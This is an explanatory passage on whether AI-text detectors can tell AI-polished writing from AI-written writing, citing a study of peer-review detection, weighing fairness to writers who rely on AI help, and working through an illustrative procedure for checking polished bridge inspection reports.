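Some organizations want software that can distinguish text AI has polished from text it has written. Several conferences and journals let peer reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to write one. The March 2026 study *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* tested whether detectors can enforce that rule. The researchers had language models polish human reviews from 2017 or earlier and write new reviews of the same papers, then ran five detectors on the results.

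Every detector labeled some polished reviews as AI-written. On the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero mislabeled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews, and the open-source Fast-DetectGPT mislabeled 4.6%. The other two detectors almost never made this mistake, but they missed more than half of the reviews that AI had written.

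An error rate of 3% is high when the result is an accusation of misconduct. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If people had written all of them and then polished them with AI, that rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. The risk also depends on the polishing tool. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. Light edits, such as Grammarly's, mostly avoided the problem, which is another reason to ask for small changes.

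Pangram also labeled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human-written, so it would be poor at finding polished text. GPTZero gave that label to only 10.5%. But when the researchers put polished reviews through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, GPTZero labeled 65.6% of them as AI-written, so an honest reviewer who used a humanizer out of caution would look much more suspicious.

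Mixed authorship also makes estimates of AI use unreliable. The detector Pangram classed as AI-written more than 90% of the reviews that a model had expanded from a person's own main points. The researchers therefore doubt the claim that AI fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Detectors may do better with the longer text of whole papers, since these reviews averaged only about 350 words.

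Even a perfect detector would show only that a tool had changed the text, not whether the tool had removed "very" or "possible". If nearly everyone polishes their writing with AI, it would also flag nearly every document.

### Writers who need the help

Requiring reviewers to read the raw text would hurt some writers more than others. A nurse with dyslexia or an engineer working in a third language may use AI so that readers pay attention to the content instead of the spelling. Showing reviewers the raw version would draw attention back to the spelling. It could also mislead them, because clumsy English can hide good work, as experiments by Cowgill and colleagues suggest.

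The Civil Justice Council's interim report partly allows for this by exempting software that only corrects spelling or grammar, or that makes a computer accessible to a disabled user. But someone who needs help restructuring a confusing sentence needs more than a spelling correction, and the tool may have to rephrase their evidence.

A fairer rule is to let reviewers read the polished version but keep the original available. Courts in England and Wales already do this with translations. When a witness writes in a foreign language, the translator signs the original and certifies that the translation is accurate. The judge can read the English, and a party who doubts a phrase can check it against the original. The Civil Justice Council has asked whether courts should accept machine translation on similar terms, partly because people without lawyers may not be able to afford a translator.

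This arrangement answers most of the objection, but it could still be unfair if reviewers opened originals mainly for writers with foreign names. They should apply the same test to every writer, such as whether the tool deleted a hedge about an important finding. To hide signs of dyslexia while keeping the writer's doubt, the tool could also correct the spelling in the extracts it shows, changing "Posible pnumonia??" to "Possible pneumonia??".

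Writers may become guarded if they know someone will keep their first draft. The tenant with the moldy flat might not want the housing officer to see the furious version. If employees expect their managers to use rough drafts against them, they may write those drafts somewhere else, and the saved "original" will already be polished.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it restores | What it costs | What researchers have measured |
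|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for smaller edits | Nothing, but it prevents much of the loss | Rougher prose | Grammar-only requests kept 98–100% of the toxicity signal |
| Check the raw text first | Any sign the writer left | Reading time, and exposure of weak spelling | A simulated moderator found 73% of the most hostile senders in raw text and 6% in polished text |
| Keep the original and show changes | Any sign the writer left, if someone looks | Storage, privacy and cluttered comparisons | California's law requires a saved AI draft but no measure of errors caught |
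| List removed hedges | Doubt only | Reading time, and false comfort when the list misses something | One model judged the level of doubt correctly in 78% of clinical phrases |
| Use tests and data | No signs, but it finds some faults directly | Access to data and the work of writing tests | One program caught 14 of 16 errors in numbers |
| Question the writer | Doubts and reasons the writer remembers | Time for both people, and an advantage for confident speakers | Courts rely on it, but the legal reports above give no detection rates |
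| Detect polish | Nothing | False accusations | Three of five detectors called 3–5% of polished reviews AI-written |

### A procedure for 100 reports

Suppose a team has 18 hours to review 100 AI-polished bridge inspection reports, 20 of which have a serious flaw. All the numbers here are invented. Before polishing, 12 of the flawed reports and 16 of the other 80 contained a warning sign, such as "couldn't get close enough to see". Polishing removed the sign from 10 of the flawed reports and 12 of the others. A full check takes half an hour, includes a call to the inspector and always finds the flaw if there is one.

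1. The inspectors' writing tool saves each original and polishes it with instructions to keep every expression of doubt.
2. A program compares the two versions and lists the doubts that disappeared anyway, with the spelling corrected. It finds the deleted signs in 9 of the 10 flawed reports and 11 of the 12 sound ones.
3. The team spends 2 hours reading the lists. Together with the 6 reports that still show a sign, they now have 26 reports to check fully. This takes 13 hours and finds 11 flawed reports.
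4. Another program recalculates the figures in all 100 reports from the raw measurements. It finds errors in 3 more flawed reports, which the team confirms in half an hour.
5. The team spends the last two and a half hours on full checks of 5 reports drawn at random from the remaining 71.

Six of those 71 reports are flawed, so the 5 random checks find 5 × 6/71, or about 0.4 flawed reports on average. In total, the team can expect to catch about 14 of the 20. With only the polished reports, it could have spent all 18 hours on 36 full checks. It would have found 2 flawed reports among the 6 that still showed a sign and, on average, 30 × 18/94, or about 5.7, more through 30 random checks, for a total of about 8.

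The random checks add little to one batch, but they help the team estimate how many flawed reports it is missing. Over ten similar batches, 50 random checks would find about four that had passed every other step.

In the example, most of the originals contain no warning sign, which is optimistic. The hospital documents that Du and colleagues studied contained nearly eight marked phrases each. If polishing removed something from every bridge report, the team would have to check all 100, which would take 50 hours. They would then have to rank the deletions by what depends on them, putting a missing "might" about whether a crack has grown ahead of one about when someone last painted the railings.
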